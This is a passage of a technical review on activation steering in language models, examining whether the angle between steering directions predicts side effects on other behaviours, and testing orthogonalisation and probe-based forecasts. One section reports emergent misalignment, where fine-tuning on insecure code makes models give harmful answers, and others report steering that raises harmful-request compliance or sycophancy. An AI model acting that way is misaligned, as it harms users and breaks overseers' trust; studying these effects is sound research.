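In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prompted three models to "be concise", "be polite" or adopt one of ten other styles. One of the three, Qwen3-8B, then compared each reply with one written without a style instruction and judged which showed more of each of the twelve styles. If an instruction had no effect on another style, its replies should win about half the time. Replies from models told to be concise were judged more expert only 25.6% of the time and more helpful only 23.2%.

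This result is not direct evidence about the angle between two directions, because the experiment did not edit activations. Part of the effect may come from the text itself, since a short answer has less room to display knowledge. The judge also tended to rate longer replies as friendlier and more empathetic.

Several effects were asymmetric. Telling a model to be expert made its replies seem more efficient (66.0%), but telling it to be efficient made them seem less expert. Telling it to be empathetic made its replies seem more impartial (57.6%), but telling it to be impartial made them seem less empathetic (40.1%). A single cosine between two styles could not explain these opposite effects. However, the instruction "be efficient" and the judge's efficiency assessment may involve different concepts, so this is weaker evidence for the third view than a similar asymmetry in activation steering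 would be.

Cho and colleagues steered activations only when they tried to repair the side effects. They kept the instruction to be concise and added an "expert" steering vector to Llama-3-8B. The share of replies judged more expert than the neutral ones rose from 28% to 66%, but the share judged more concise fell from 81% to 37%. Asking for both styles in the prompt did slightly better on each, with 71% and 48%. When the instruction was to be efficient, adding a "helpful" vector similarly lowered the share judged more efficient from 53% to about 32%. Some other pairs showed no such conflict. When Qwen3-8B was told to be polite, adding an "efficient" vector raised the share judged more polite from 70% to 96%, but efficiency hardly changed. They compared the steered replies with neutral ones and did not test a random vector of the same size as a control.

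Fuentes and Mueller found a related effect when they steered towards a user's expertise. They scored the models' answers to career questions with two readability formulas, which use sentence length, syllables and uncommon words. Steering towards expertise made the answers harder to read, and steering away from it made them simpler. They had predicted this because people also adapt their language to what a listener knows. Whether this is a side effect depends on what the person steering wanted. Their main experiments didn't include a random direction either, but general damage is an unlikely cause because steering in the two directions had opposite effects.

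Differences in steering strength can look like differences between methods. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method of steering towards compassion lengthened replies from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at high strengths, while two others did not lengthen them. The first method also moved the activations much further, which may explain the extra length, rather than the method itself. Steering towards honesty left reply length stable with all three methods.

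### Separating the direction from the push

Any sufficiently strong push degrades a model's text, so a lower score after steering doesn't by itself show that two concepts are linked. A simple check is to repeat the experiment with the sign reversed. Let Δ(α) be the change in the other behaviour at strength α. It splits into two parts:

direction-specific part = ½ [Δ(α) − Δ(−α)]

shared part = ½ [Δ(α) + Δ(−α)]

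If a push towards politeness lowers a competence score by 8 points and an equal push away from it lowers the score by 2, then 3 points of the first drop are specific to the direction and 5 are shared by both pushes. Most of the drop that seemed to come from politeness would then be general damage. Ong and colleagues measure coupling as a slope, which removes the shared part as long as the steering strengths are symmetric around zero.

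*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) found that weak steering sometimes improved scores on unrelated measures. Reversing the direction removed or reversed these gains, so they depended on the direction and were not a general benefit of small disturbances. The paper also found that side effects generally grew as steering became more effective, and that no activation method offered a better overall trade-off than prompting.

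Reversal cannot show that a side effect is peculiar to one concept, because a random direction may also raise a score one way and lower it the other. This requires comparisons with other directions. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) used three kinds:

- random directions of the same length
- directions found from the same examples with shuffled labels
- directions strong enough to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount

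The third kind of control is the most demanding, because two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. Real steering vectors moved the target behaviour by 0.124 on average, while all three controls had effects near zero. This is good evidence that steering affects its target specifically. The same controls would work for side effects, but the paper applied them only to the target.

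Comparison with a random direction may also be too weak a test. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), a Llama model responded to the steering vector for a task but not to other directions of the same size. A Qwen model also responded to several other structured directions, and less strongly to a random one. In such a model, a side effect could be larger than the one a random direction causes and still occur with many unrelated concepts. To show that politeness in particular lowers competence, a researcher would also have to steer with vectors for concepts unrelated to either.

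The same paper found that the usual steering vector was much larger than the natural difference between activations for the two tasks, and that it had almost no effect when scaled down to that size. Effective steering can therefore push activations well outside their normal range, where side effects may not reflect how the model relates the concepts in ordinary text.

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, steered Qwen3-8B with two trait vectors at once, testing all 171 pairs of 19 traits. Some pairs weakened both traits, even though each had responded well to steering alone. This never happened when one of the traits was already part of the model's default behaviour. Without a random second vector as a control, it is hard to know whether the traits conflicted or the combined push was too strong.

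## Whether the angle between two directions predicts the side effect

Braun's rule is that two concepts can change independently only if their directions are at right angles. The rule is exact at the layer of the edit, but the first and third views disagree mainly about whether it also holds for what a model writes. Testing this requires measuring both the angle and the side effect for many pairs of behaviours. Ong and colleagues did this on the largest scale and found that the angle predicts little about the side effect, but several smaller studies found that it predicts a good deal.

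### A matrix of side effects

Ong and colleagues studied 67 behaviours, from empathy and humour to fixing bugs with the smallest possible change, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each behaviour they wrote about 50 pairs of prompts, one expressing it and one suppressing it, and used the difference of means at a middle layer as its direction. They steered only the behaviours whose direction reliably moved their own score the right way, which left 52, 52 and 47 in the three models, but side effects could appear in any of the 67.

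The entry M_ij of their matrix is the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j. They computed it in four steps:

1. For each steered behaviour, they found the widest range of strengths at which the text stayed coherent, and chose five evenly spaced strengths within it.
2. At each strength, the model answered 96 prompts four times each. The prompts came from six settings, such as coding, emotional support and borderline-harmful requests, because a behaviour like refusal can change only where there is an occasion for it.
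3. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.
4. For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the 20 scores for behaviour j against steering strength. M_ij is the average slope of these lines over the 96 prompts.

Multiplying the slope by the width of the range gives the change in score across it. The procedure took about 128,000 answers per model.

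After correction for the thousands of tests, 33% of the pairs in Gemma-3-4B showed a significant side effect, as did 49% in Gemma-3-12B and 50% in Qwen2.5-7B. That is 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, but a few were much larger. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised the score for initiative by 1.09 points.

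Random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. This check was small, but the effects being studied were so much larger that general damage is unlikely to explain most of them. Matrices built from two separate halves of the prompts also agreed well, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86. The scores are less certain. A second judge model ranked answers almost identically to the first, but when one of the researchers rated 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, only four met the standard of agreement the researchers had set.

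### One pattern behind most of the variance

A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in each matrix. Each side effect is predicted by multiplying one number for the steered behaviour by another for the measured behaviour. The pattern orders behaviours from terse to elaborate. Steering towards a behaviour at the elaborate end raises initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching, and lowers punchiness and the tendency to give minimal answers. Cho and colleagues' finding that concise replies seem less expert and less helpful is probably part of the same pattern.

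Answer length explains only part of the pattern. A simple model in which steering changes answer length, which in turn changes the scores, explained at most 19% of the variance. Between 43% and 50% of the significant side effects came mostly from something other than the pattern, and at least 80% kept their sign when Ong and colleagues removed it.

The same 67 behaviours vary together much less in ordinary answers than they do as side effects of steering. When Ong and colleagues scored unsteered text, the strongest pattern accounted for only 8.6 to 10.0% of the variance. This figure is not quite comparable with the one for side effects, because only the unsteered scores were standardised. With both standardised, the side effects had the equivalent of about 5 independent patterns and the unsteered scores about 30. The strongest patterns in the two sets of scores were also not much alike, as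 the rank correlation between their weights on the 67 behaviours was 0.05, 0.27 and 0.19 in the three models.

Behaviours that rise together under steering mostly don't rise together from one ordinary answer to the next. This is evidence against the simplest account of inherited correlations, in which steering one behaviour just brings along whatever usually accompanies it.

But the first view concerns the text a model learned from, whereas the unsteered text was the model's own answers to prompts. An instruction-tuned assistant may answer nearly every prompt in similar detail, in which case elaboration would explain little of the variation between its answers, even if terse and elaborate writing differ consistently across the training text. Scores for single answers are also noisier than slopes averaged over 96 prompts, and noise spreads variance over many patterns. The result is therefore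 evidence against an explanation based on correlations in the model's normal behaviour, but much weaker evidence against one based on correlations in its training text.

The prompts used to build the vectors may explain the second view. A prompt that asks for a behaviour often asks the model to do something extra, such as give examples, add comments or list alternatives. Contrasting such prompts with ones that suppress the behaviour could leave the same "do more" component in dozens of vectors. Ong and colleagues found a component shared across their directions but did not test whether it came from the prompts.

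### Effects with opposite signs

In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness makes the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough. The two effects had opposite signs like this in 18% to 26% of the pairs where both were significant, depending on the model. There were 39 such pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 95 in Gemma-3-12B and 53 in Qwen2.5-7B. A stricter test of both effects together confirmed all 39 in Gemma-3-4B, 89 of the 90 testable pairs in Gemma-3-12B and 46 of the 53 in Qwen2.5-7B.

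Cosine similarity cannot predict these asymmetric results, because cos(v_i, v_j) = cos(v_j, v_i). They are expected under the third view, because links in the later layers can run only one way.

The argument is sound, but a symmetric measure could still predict the correct sign for 87 to 91% of the effects in these pairs. It could be right about both effects when their signs agree, and about one of the two when they don't. Asymmetry alone doesn't explain why cosine does much worse than that.

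It also doesn't prove that the later layers are responsible. The direction r_j that best reads behaviour j usually differs from the direction v_j that steers it, so r_j · v_i need not equal r_i · v_j even at a single layer. The reversals rule out predictions based on the angle between two steering vectors, but not predictions based on the angle between a steering vector and a reading direction.

### How much cosine explains

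To measure how well cosine predicts side effects, Ong and colleagues left out one behaviour at a time and fitted a straight line relating cosine to side effect for the remaining pairs. They then used the line to predict the side effects between the omitted behaviour and the others, in both directions. They also tried several variants, including whitened directions. The table gives the share of variance explained.

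| Model | Raw cosine | Best variant |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.1% | 21.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.9% | 23.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.4% | 19.4% |

Whitening worked best for the Gemma models and raw cosine for Qwen, so a researcher would have to measure the side effects to know which to use. Most of the best variants' predictive power came from the component that the directions share, and without it they explained at most 3.2%. But removing that component before computing raw cosine in Gemma-3-12B raised the share explained from 0.9% to 23.1%, so no single correction works in every case.

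Cosine appears to predict side effects somewhat better when only the significant ones are counted. It explained 30% of the variance in those effects in Qwen2.5-7B and, after the shared component was removed, 35% in Gemma-3-12B. Ong and colleagues added these checks after settling the main analysis, and the restriction can't be applied in advance because it requires knowing which effects are significant.

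Researchers disagree most sharply about whether overlap with the refusal direction predicts side effects. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found that this overlap closely tracked the effect of steering on safety in five of six models. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between overlap and the effect on refusal in any of the three models they tested.

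### Forecasting through the later layers

Ong and colleagues instead predict side effects with the product r_j · W v_i from the third view. They trained a linear probe r_j for each behaviour four or five layers after the edit, and fitted W to predict that layer's activations from those at the edited layer. Both the probes and W used fewer than 2,100 unsteered answers per model. Unlike cosine, this method also covers behaviours that nobody has managed to steer.

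They tested it on behaviours left out of the analysis, and only on side effects that the probes could measure reliably in ordinary text. The table gives the average rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects. In each cell, the first number is for a new steered behaviour and the second is for a new affected behaviour.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
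| Raw cosine | 0.145 / 0.197 | 0.135 / 0.143 | 0.282 / 0.229 |
| Whitened cosine | 0.244 / 0.275 | 0.274 / 0.320 | 0.248 / 0.208 |
| Probe without W (r_j · v_i) | 0.288 / 0.223 | 0.338 / 0.290 | 0.248 / 0.240 |
| Propagation (r_j · W v_i) | 0.354 / 0.269 | 0.393 / 0.341 | 0.352 / 0.365 |
| Copying the nearest measured behaviour | 0.466 / 0.323 | 0.518 / 0.395 | 0.523 / 0.516 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.827 / 0.794 | 0.890 / 0.865 | 0.907 / 0.888 |

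Propagation beat raw cosine in all six comparisons, five of them by a statistically significant margin. It did roughly as well as whitened cosine for new affected behaviours in the Gemma models and better elsewhere. But much of its advantage did not come from modelling the later layers. For new steered behaviours in the Gemma models, more than two-thirds of the improvement over raw cosine came from replacing the second steering vector with a probe, and the rest came from adding W. In Qwen2.5-7B, almost all of the improvement came from W. When Ong and colleagues included the behaviours that the probes read poorly, propagation did slightly worse than the plain probe in Gemma-3-12B.

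The most successful method in the table uses the angle between steering vectors. For a new vector, it finds the already measured vector with the highest cosine similarity and copies its side effects. This relies on the later layers being roughly linear, so that two vectors pointing in similar directions have similar effects on every behaviour. It doesn't follow that either vector will strengthen the other's behaviour. The method also needs measured side effects to copy, so it can't predict them from the angle alone.

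Propagation and raw cosine are much closer in how well they predict the sign of a side effect. Among the 10% of side effects that propagation predicted to be largest, it got the sign right in 68%, 78% and 71% of cases in the three models, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Among the 10% that raw cosine predicted to be largest, it got the sign right in 66%, 75% and 67% of cases. On matched cases, the differences between the two methods were too small to distinguish from zero. When an effect predicted to be among the largest 10% really was, both methods got its sign right about 90% of the time or more. A large cosine is therefore a useful warning about which way a behaviour might move, even though cosine is poor at ranking side effects.

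Neither method predicts the size of the side effects well. Size depends most on which behaviour is affected, since some behaviours shift easily whatever the steering vector. The affected behaviour alone explained 34 to 49% of the variance in size, compared with 5 to 15% for the steered behaviour alone.

Propagation still predicts side effects much less well than the noise limit allows, and the map W is not the main reason. When Ong and colleagues ran the steering, recorded the actual change in activations at the later layer and applied the same probes to it, the rank correlations hardly improved, except in Gemma-3-12B. When they instead fitted new reading directions to the measured side effects, the correlations for new steered behaviours reached 0.65 to 0.70. The activations a few layers after the edit therefore contain much more information about the side effects than probes trained on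 ordinary text can extract. Steering may push activations outside the range found in the probes' training data.

### Word vectors inside language models

The best evidence that the angle predicts the side effect comes from editing the input vector a language model looks up for each word. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, studied 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and beautiful–ugly, in Gemma-3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They found a direction for each scale by averaging the differences between the vectors for ten pairs of opposites. They moved a word's vector along one scale and asked the model to place the word on another. For example, moving "winter" towards "beautiful" also made the model more likely to associate it with "kind". Across the scales, these side effects were proportional to the cosine between the two directions.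 The relationship was somewhat weaker in Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models.

The overlaps also resemble the way people connect these ideas. In a survey of 1,750 Americans, respondents' ratings of words on a scale had correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 with the words' positions on that scale in the model. Whitening the vectors reduced the match with human ratings by about 20%. Kozlowski and colleagues conclude that some overlap is part of what the words mean, and that forcing directions apart may distort them.

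These results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the third view, because the angle predicted the outcome even though the edited word vector still had to pass through every layer of the model. But if people usually describe beautiful things as kind, a model could learn overlapping directions for beauty and kindness, or its later layers could infer kindness from beauty. Both would produce larger side effects between more closely related scales, so the results don't distinguish between them. The edit was also gentler than most steering. It changed one word by about a third of its vector's length and then restored the original length, whereas Ong and colleagues steered every token and measured how the model wrote.

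### Nervous and careless

A test with personality traits is closer to ordinary steering. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) computed difference-of-means vectors for ten traits and found a cosine of 0.60 between "nervous" and "careless". They steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the "nervous" vector alone and had another model score its responses for both traits from 0 to 100.

| Strength of "nervous" | Nervous score | Careless score |
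|---|---|---|
| −1 | 6.6 | 1.9 |
| 0 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 96.8 | 18.2 |

As steering strength increased from 0 to 2, nervousness rose by 83.8 points and carelessness by 15.4, or 18% as much. The side effect had the sign the cosine predicts and grew steadily with strength. Steering with "inventive" and "nervous" together gave a careless score of 11.2, exactly the sum of their separate effects.

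The angle predicts the size of the side effect less well. At strength 1, the "careless" vector raised carelessness by 81 points. If the vectors have similar lengths, a cosine of 0.60 means that "nervous" contains about 0.6 of a "careless" vector, so a linear response would give a rise of nearly 50 points. Steering with "nervous" actually raised carelessness by 7.7 points, so a prediction from the angle alone would have been about six times too high. The "nervous" vector may be shorter, or carelessness may respond only above some threshold of steering strength.

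Feng and colleagues contrast this with "outgoing" and "compassionate", which they treat as independent. With "outgoing" fixed at strength 1, varying "compassionate" from −1 to 2 never moved extraversion by more than 1.2 points from its baseline. That agrees with the rule, but the model was already very compassionate without steering, so there was little room for even the intended effect. The side effect was about 11% of the main effect, not far below the 18% for the overlapping pair.

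In another of their tests, two vectors with a cosine of 0.60 had opposite effects on the share of harmful requests that the model answered. At strength 1, "careless" raised it from 25.3% to 29.1%, and "nervous" lowered it to 21.1%. The differences are small, but evidently two vectors can overlap this much without affecting a third behaviour in the same way.

Feng and colleagues attribute the overlaps to stereotypes in the training text, such as descriptions of anxious people as inattentive, but they did not measure any text. The second view could explain the same cosines, because a model told to act nervous may also write careless answers, and the difference of means would then include both traits. The vectors for "calm" and "dependable" have a cosine of 0.75. The unsteered model showed these two traits most strongly, so their vectors may also both point partly towards its default manner.

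### Interference between unrelated features

A model might infer carelessness from nervousness, but it is unlikely to infer one concept from an unrelated one. In *Signal in the Noise* (2025; published at ICLR 2026), Gong, Lai and colleagues therefore studied pairs of sparse-autoencoder features with dissimilar meanings. In Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small, steering along one feature shifted next-word predictions towards words associated with the other, and the shift grew with the cosine between the two features. This relationship remained after controlling for similarity in meaning, which favours direct overlap over inference in the later layers as the explanation. However, a second, gradient-based steering method had effects about ten times as large that depended much less on the cosine.

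Many of the overlapping pairs appeared in both models, and for some topics their influence carried over to much larger models. Gong and colleagues conclude that superposition is not random. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) suggests how training data could produce this agreement. It compares small classifiers that were trained separately. When the inputs were uncorrelated, the networks arranged their classes in mostly different ways, and the cosines in one network had a correlation of only 0.17 to 0.18 with those in another. The correlation was 0.25 to 0.47 when the inputs were correlated in pairs, and 0.80 to 0.92 when they were correlated globally. If language models behave similarly, shared overlaps point to shared statistics in their training text.

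Most of the shared overlaps make no obvious sense. Gong and colleagues had two language models look for a plausible association in 459,229 of these pairs, and at least one model found one in only 27.7%. In a separate test, a model compared a strongly overlapping pair with a weakly overlapping one and judged the strongly overlapping pair to be more related 64.3% of the time. The overlaps that neither model could explain may reflect correlations too subtle for a reader to notice. For example, Gong and colleagues guess that "Beethoven" overlaps with frustration because writers often mention his deafness, but they did not check this against any training text.

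Geometry can also help predict how widely a side effect spreads, though not which behaviours will change. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) examined 300 features in each of four models. Before steering, Duan measured how crowded each feature's direction was by other features, how often the feature was active at the same time as others, and how it directly affected the next word. These measures predicted the consistency and spread of the effects better than the feature's frequency or usual strength did.

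The most useful measure varied by model. Crowding was best in GPT-2-small, the direct effect on the next word was best for predicting spread in Pythia-70M, and the directions that detect features were best in Gemma-2-2B, where prediction was weakest overall. Choosing features by their predicted cleanliness reduced the spread on new text in GPT-2-small and Llama-3.1-8B, but only partially in Gemma-2-2B. In Pythia-70M, it mainly made the effects more consistent. Duan therefore offers the method as a way to screen features and does not claim that one geometric cause operates in every model.

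### Fine-tuning that spreads to other behaviours

Changing a model's weights can produce a similar side effect. A model trained further on a narrow set of flawed examples, such as insecure code, sometimes starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. This is called emergent misalignment. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta et al., ACL 2026) explains it by overlap between feature directions. If training pushes activations along the direction for insecure code, it should, like steering, also strengthen any toxic features that overlap with that direction.

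One study tested this by selecting the 100 sparse-autoencoder features most closely associated with each kind of text and averaging the highest cosines between the groups. In Gemma-2 2B, the average was 0.209 for insecure code and toxic text but only 0.047 for secure code and toxic text, about what the best match among 100 random directions would give. Incorrect advice on health, careers and law was also closer to toxic text than correct advice was. The table compares the cosines with the number of misaligned answers after training on insecure code.

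| Model | Cosine with toxic features | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.209 | 97 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.173 | 63 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.139 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.303 | 35 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.168 | 81 |

Within the Gemma family, a smaller cosine goes with fewer misaligned answers. This relationship does not hold across families: Llama-3.1 8B has the largest cosine but fewer misaligned answers than three of the other models. Training on *secure* code also produced 56 misaligned answers in Gemma-2 2B, where the cosine was near chance.

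Minegishi and colleagues then removed the half of a mixed training set that lay closest to toxic features, and misaligned answers fell from 87 to 57. Removing half at random left 84, and removing examples chosen by a language model that read them left 59. The distance is therefore useful in practice, but this is weak evidence that the angle causes misalignment to spread, because the distance filter and the language model may both have simply found the worst examples. Minegishi and colleagues describe their analysis as primarily correlational and propose moving the features closer together or further apart as the decisive test. They suggest that insecure code lies near toxic language because the two occur together in online forums, but they did not count how often this happens.

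### From the training text to the side effect

No published study appears to have measured or set the correlation between two concepts in a language model's pretraining text and then measured both the angle between their directions and the side effect of steering. Each of the closest studies omits part of this. Prieto and colleagues related word statistics to angles in small networks but didn't edit the networks. Kozlowski and colleagues measured angles and side effects but compared them with human ratings instead of word counts. Siu and colleagues note that the theory behind their own suggestion, superposition, still relies on toy models.

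Mueller and colleagues set a correlation and then steered, but they controlled the correlation only in the sentences used to train their extractors. When positive sentiment and science always occurred together in those sentences, steering tended to change the example texts they examined in several ways at once. This supports the second view more than the first, although it is based on a few examples.

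Researchers could separate all three views by training otherwise identical models on texts that differ only in how often nurses are women, and then steering the models. This would also be the most direct test of the first view. If the first view is right, the angle between "nurse" and "female" would shrink as the correlation grew, even when researchers estimated both directions from balanced examples, and the side effect would grow as the angle shrank. If the second view is right, balanced examples would give nearly the same angle in every model, and the side effect would mostly disappear. If the third view is right, the side effect could grow while the angle stayed the same.

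## Whether separating the directions removes the side effect

Orthogonalisation is an easier way to test the first view than training matching models on different texts. An editor adjusts two overlapping directions until they no longer overlap, then checks whether the side effect goes away. The adjustment removes measured overlap whatever its source, whereas balancing the examples removes only the part that comes from the estimate. Any side effect that remains needs another explanation.

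### What orthogonalisation guarantees

Take two vectors of length 1, v₁ and v₂, with a cosine of 0.6. The part of v₂ that lies along v₁ is 0.6v₁. Subtracting this part and rescaling the rest to length 1 gives

v₂′ = (v₂ − 0.6v₁) / 0.8

A push along v₂′ doesn't change the reading along v₁ at the edited layer. But v₂′ has a cosine of 0.8 with v₂, so the push strengthens the intended concept a fifth less than a push of the same size along v₂ would.

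This one-sided version leaves v₁ unchanged, so pushing along v₁ still raises the reading along v₂. With more than two vectors, the Gram–Schmidt procedure repeats the subtraction one vector at a time, and the result depends on the order of the vectors. A symmetric version turns all the vectors away from each other at the same time. A mutual version subtracts from each vector its component along the other's original direction. The table shows the effect of pushing one unit along each new vector.

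| Vector used | Change in its own original reading | Change in the other's original reading | Cosine between the two new vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either, unadjusted | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| v₁, one-sided | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| v₂, one-sided | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Either, symmetric | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Either, mutual | 0.8 | 0 | −0.6 |

The cosine between the new vectors is therefore a poor predictor of how much steering with one will affect the other concept. The symmetric vectors are orthogonal, but steering with either still moves the other concept about half as much as the original vector did. Steering with either of the mutual vectors leaves the reading along the other concept's original direction unchanged, even though the two vectors have a cosine of −0.6.

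### Personality traits

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, computed a steering vector for each of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) from texts labelled high or low in that trait. The cosine was 0.68 between openness and extraversion, −0.55 between agreeableness and neuroticism, and only 0.04 between conscientiousness and extraversion. Making all five vectors orthogonal weakened steering substantially, so the researchers orthogonalised only the pairs that overlapped by more than 0.5. They suspect that some traits share a component needed for coherent answers, and that removing it pushes activations out of their natural range.

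Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (*Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, 2026) then tested whether orthogonalisation removes the side effects. They steered LLaMA-3-8B and Ministral-8B up and down on each of five personality traits, and had another model rate the answers to a personality questionnaire from 1 to 5 on every trait. The effect on a trait is the difference between its ratings under upward and downward steering, so it can't exceed 4. The table shows their results averaged over the five steered traits.

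| Model | Vectors | Effect on the target trait | Largest effect on another trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | Original | 3.08 | 3.08 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Symmetric | 3.14 | 2.86 |
| Ministral-8B | Original | 2.40 | 2.62 |
| Ministral-8B | Symmetric | 2.34 | 2.24 |

The cosines between the vectors fell to practically zero, but the largest side effect shrank by only 7% in one model and 15% in the other. It was still about as large as the intended effect. The vectors mostly kept their steering strength, unlike in the 2025 study.

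This evidence for the third view is weaker than it looks, because symmetric vectors can still overlap with the original ones. In LLaMA-3-8B, each new vector retained between 0.83 and 0.94 of its original signal. If these figures are cosines with the original vectors, the algebra behind the table of adjustments implies that each new vector has a combined overlap of 0.34 to 0.56 with the other four originals. The pushes were also strong enough to bring many effects close to the maximum, where halving an overlap might barely change the rating.

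One-sided orthogonalisation is a better test for the vectors that come late in the order, and its results were mixed. In LLaMA-3-8B, steering agreeableness moved the other four traits by 1.06 on average, compared with 2.81 for the symmetric vector, while the effect on agreeableness fell only from 3.67 to 2.67. The side effects of steering conscientiousness fell from 1.78 to 0.69. For the remaining traits, the average changed by less than half a point and sometimes rose. Bhandari and colleagues reject this method because it destroyed what the vectors meant. Two of the five vectors did steer backwards, but an arbitrary choice of sign in the algorithm can cause this, and flipping the sign corrects it. The overlap therefore seems to account for part of the side effects of steering some traits.

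Fluency also fell. With the original openness vector, answers scored 5.0 when steered up and 3.8 when steered down, compared with 4.1 to 4.4 and 2.8 to 3.2 for the adjusted vectors. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the shared components help the model write fluently. However, a mild adjustment that left cosines of up to 0.53 reduced fluency about as much as full orthogonalisation, and the scores for the original vectors came from the earlier study. Some of the loss may therefore be due to differences between the two experiments.

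Vectors can also be close to orthogonal from the start. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steered a model with 35 billion parameters on five traits, including autonomy, persistence and deference to the user. The largest cosine between any two vectors was 0.086, yet steering one trait still changed others, and the paper concludes that several distinct vectors produce the same general shift in behaviour. The vectors came from probes, whose directions tend to tilt away from correlated concepts, so the low cosines don't prove that the model represents the traits separately. But the result shows that a forecast based on angles can badly underestimate side effects. Feng and colleagues found that it can also overestimate them, as with "nervous" and "careless".

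### Vectors trained in sequence

Orthogonalisation normally happens after the vectors have been found. In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) build it into the training instead. They train a probe for one trait and use its direction as a steering vector. They then train the probe for the next trait, at a later layer, on a mix of ordinary activations and activations already shifted along the first vector by random amounts. Because the random shifts carry no information about the second trait, the second probe learns to ignore them.

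Unlike subtracting one vector from another, this method takes at least some of the later computation into account, which matters to the third view. The layers in between turn the first push from v₁ into roughly Wv₁ before it reaches the later layer, and training makes the second probe insensitive to Wv₁.

Hoppe and colleagues tested three traits at once in Llama-3-8B, aiming for high extraversion, high neuroticism and low agreeableness. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the text is, and lower is better.

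| Method | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Vectors trained separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Vectors trained in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |

The separately trained vectors probably partly cancelled each other out. Using the cosines from Bhandari and colleagues' 2025 study as a rough guide, equal pushes towards this profile would raise the extraversion reading by about 0.3 units (1 − 0.25 − 0.46), raise the neuroticism reading by 1.1 and lower the agreeableness reading by 1.3. In the experiment, extraversion also moved least and agreeableness most. The order was the same for the sequentially trained vectors, but all three effects were much larger.

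Sequential training makes it easier to combine traits, and Hoppe and colleagues report that it sharply reduced the cosines between the vectors. But a method can reach three targets at once without making steering along any one vector more selective, and their scores don't measure whether steering extraversion alone would leave agreeableness unchanged. The experiment also doesn't separate the benefit of lower cosines from the benefit of training each probe on the kind of activations it will be used on.

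*ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a cosine of −0.45 between "concise" and "expert" in Llama-3.2-3B, which fits the finding by Cho and colleagues that concise replies seem less expert, and 0.46 between "casual" and "empathetic". Adding the first pair of vectors partly cancels both, and adding the second pair overshoots. Instead of adjusting the vectors one by one, ORBIT finds the small subspace that contains all the wanted traits and makes one rotation within it towards a combined target, only for tokens whose activations point away from at least one of those traits. This improved the traits more evenly than adding the vectors did. Again, the method helps someone who wants both traits, but not someone who wants expertise without length.

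### Warm but not sycophantic

A therapy chatbot should be warm towards a patient without agreeing with everything the patient says. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tried to make Llama 2 7B Chat less sycophantic and warmer at the same time. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
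| Less sycophancy only | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| More warmth only | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, vectors simply added | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, orthogonalised method | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Steering against sycophancy lowered warmth by 35 points. Steering towards warmth hardly changed sycophancy, perhaps because it was already so high. The orthogonalised method recovered 13 points more warmth than simple addition at the same level of sycophancy, but the model remained much colder than before steering.

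The method doesn't actually turn the steering vectors. It describes an activation by how much of each vector it contains:

x = z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ + r

where u₁ and u₂ are the vectors for the two traits and r is the part of x at right angles to both. It then sets z₁ and z₂ to the values wanted and puts the activation back together. Changing z₂ leaves z₁ alone, so the two settings don't interfere and their order doesn't matter. But the activation still moves along the original u₂, and if u₁ and u₂ have a cosine of 0.6, each unit of that movement changes the dot product with u₁ by 0.6, exactly as before. Any improvement has to come from choosing better amounts of the two pushes.

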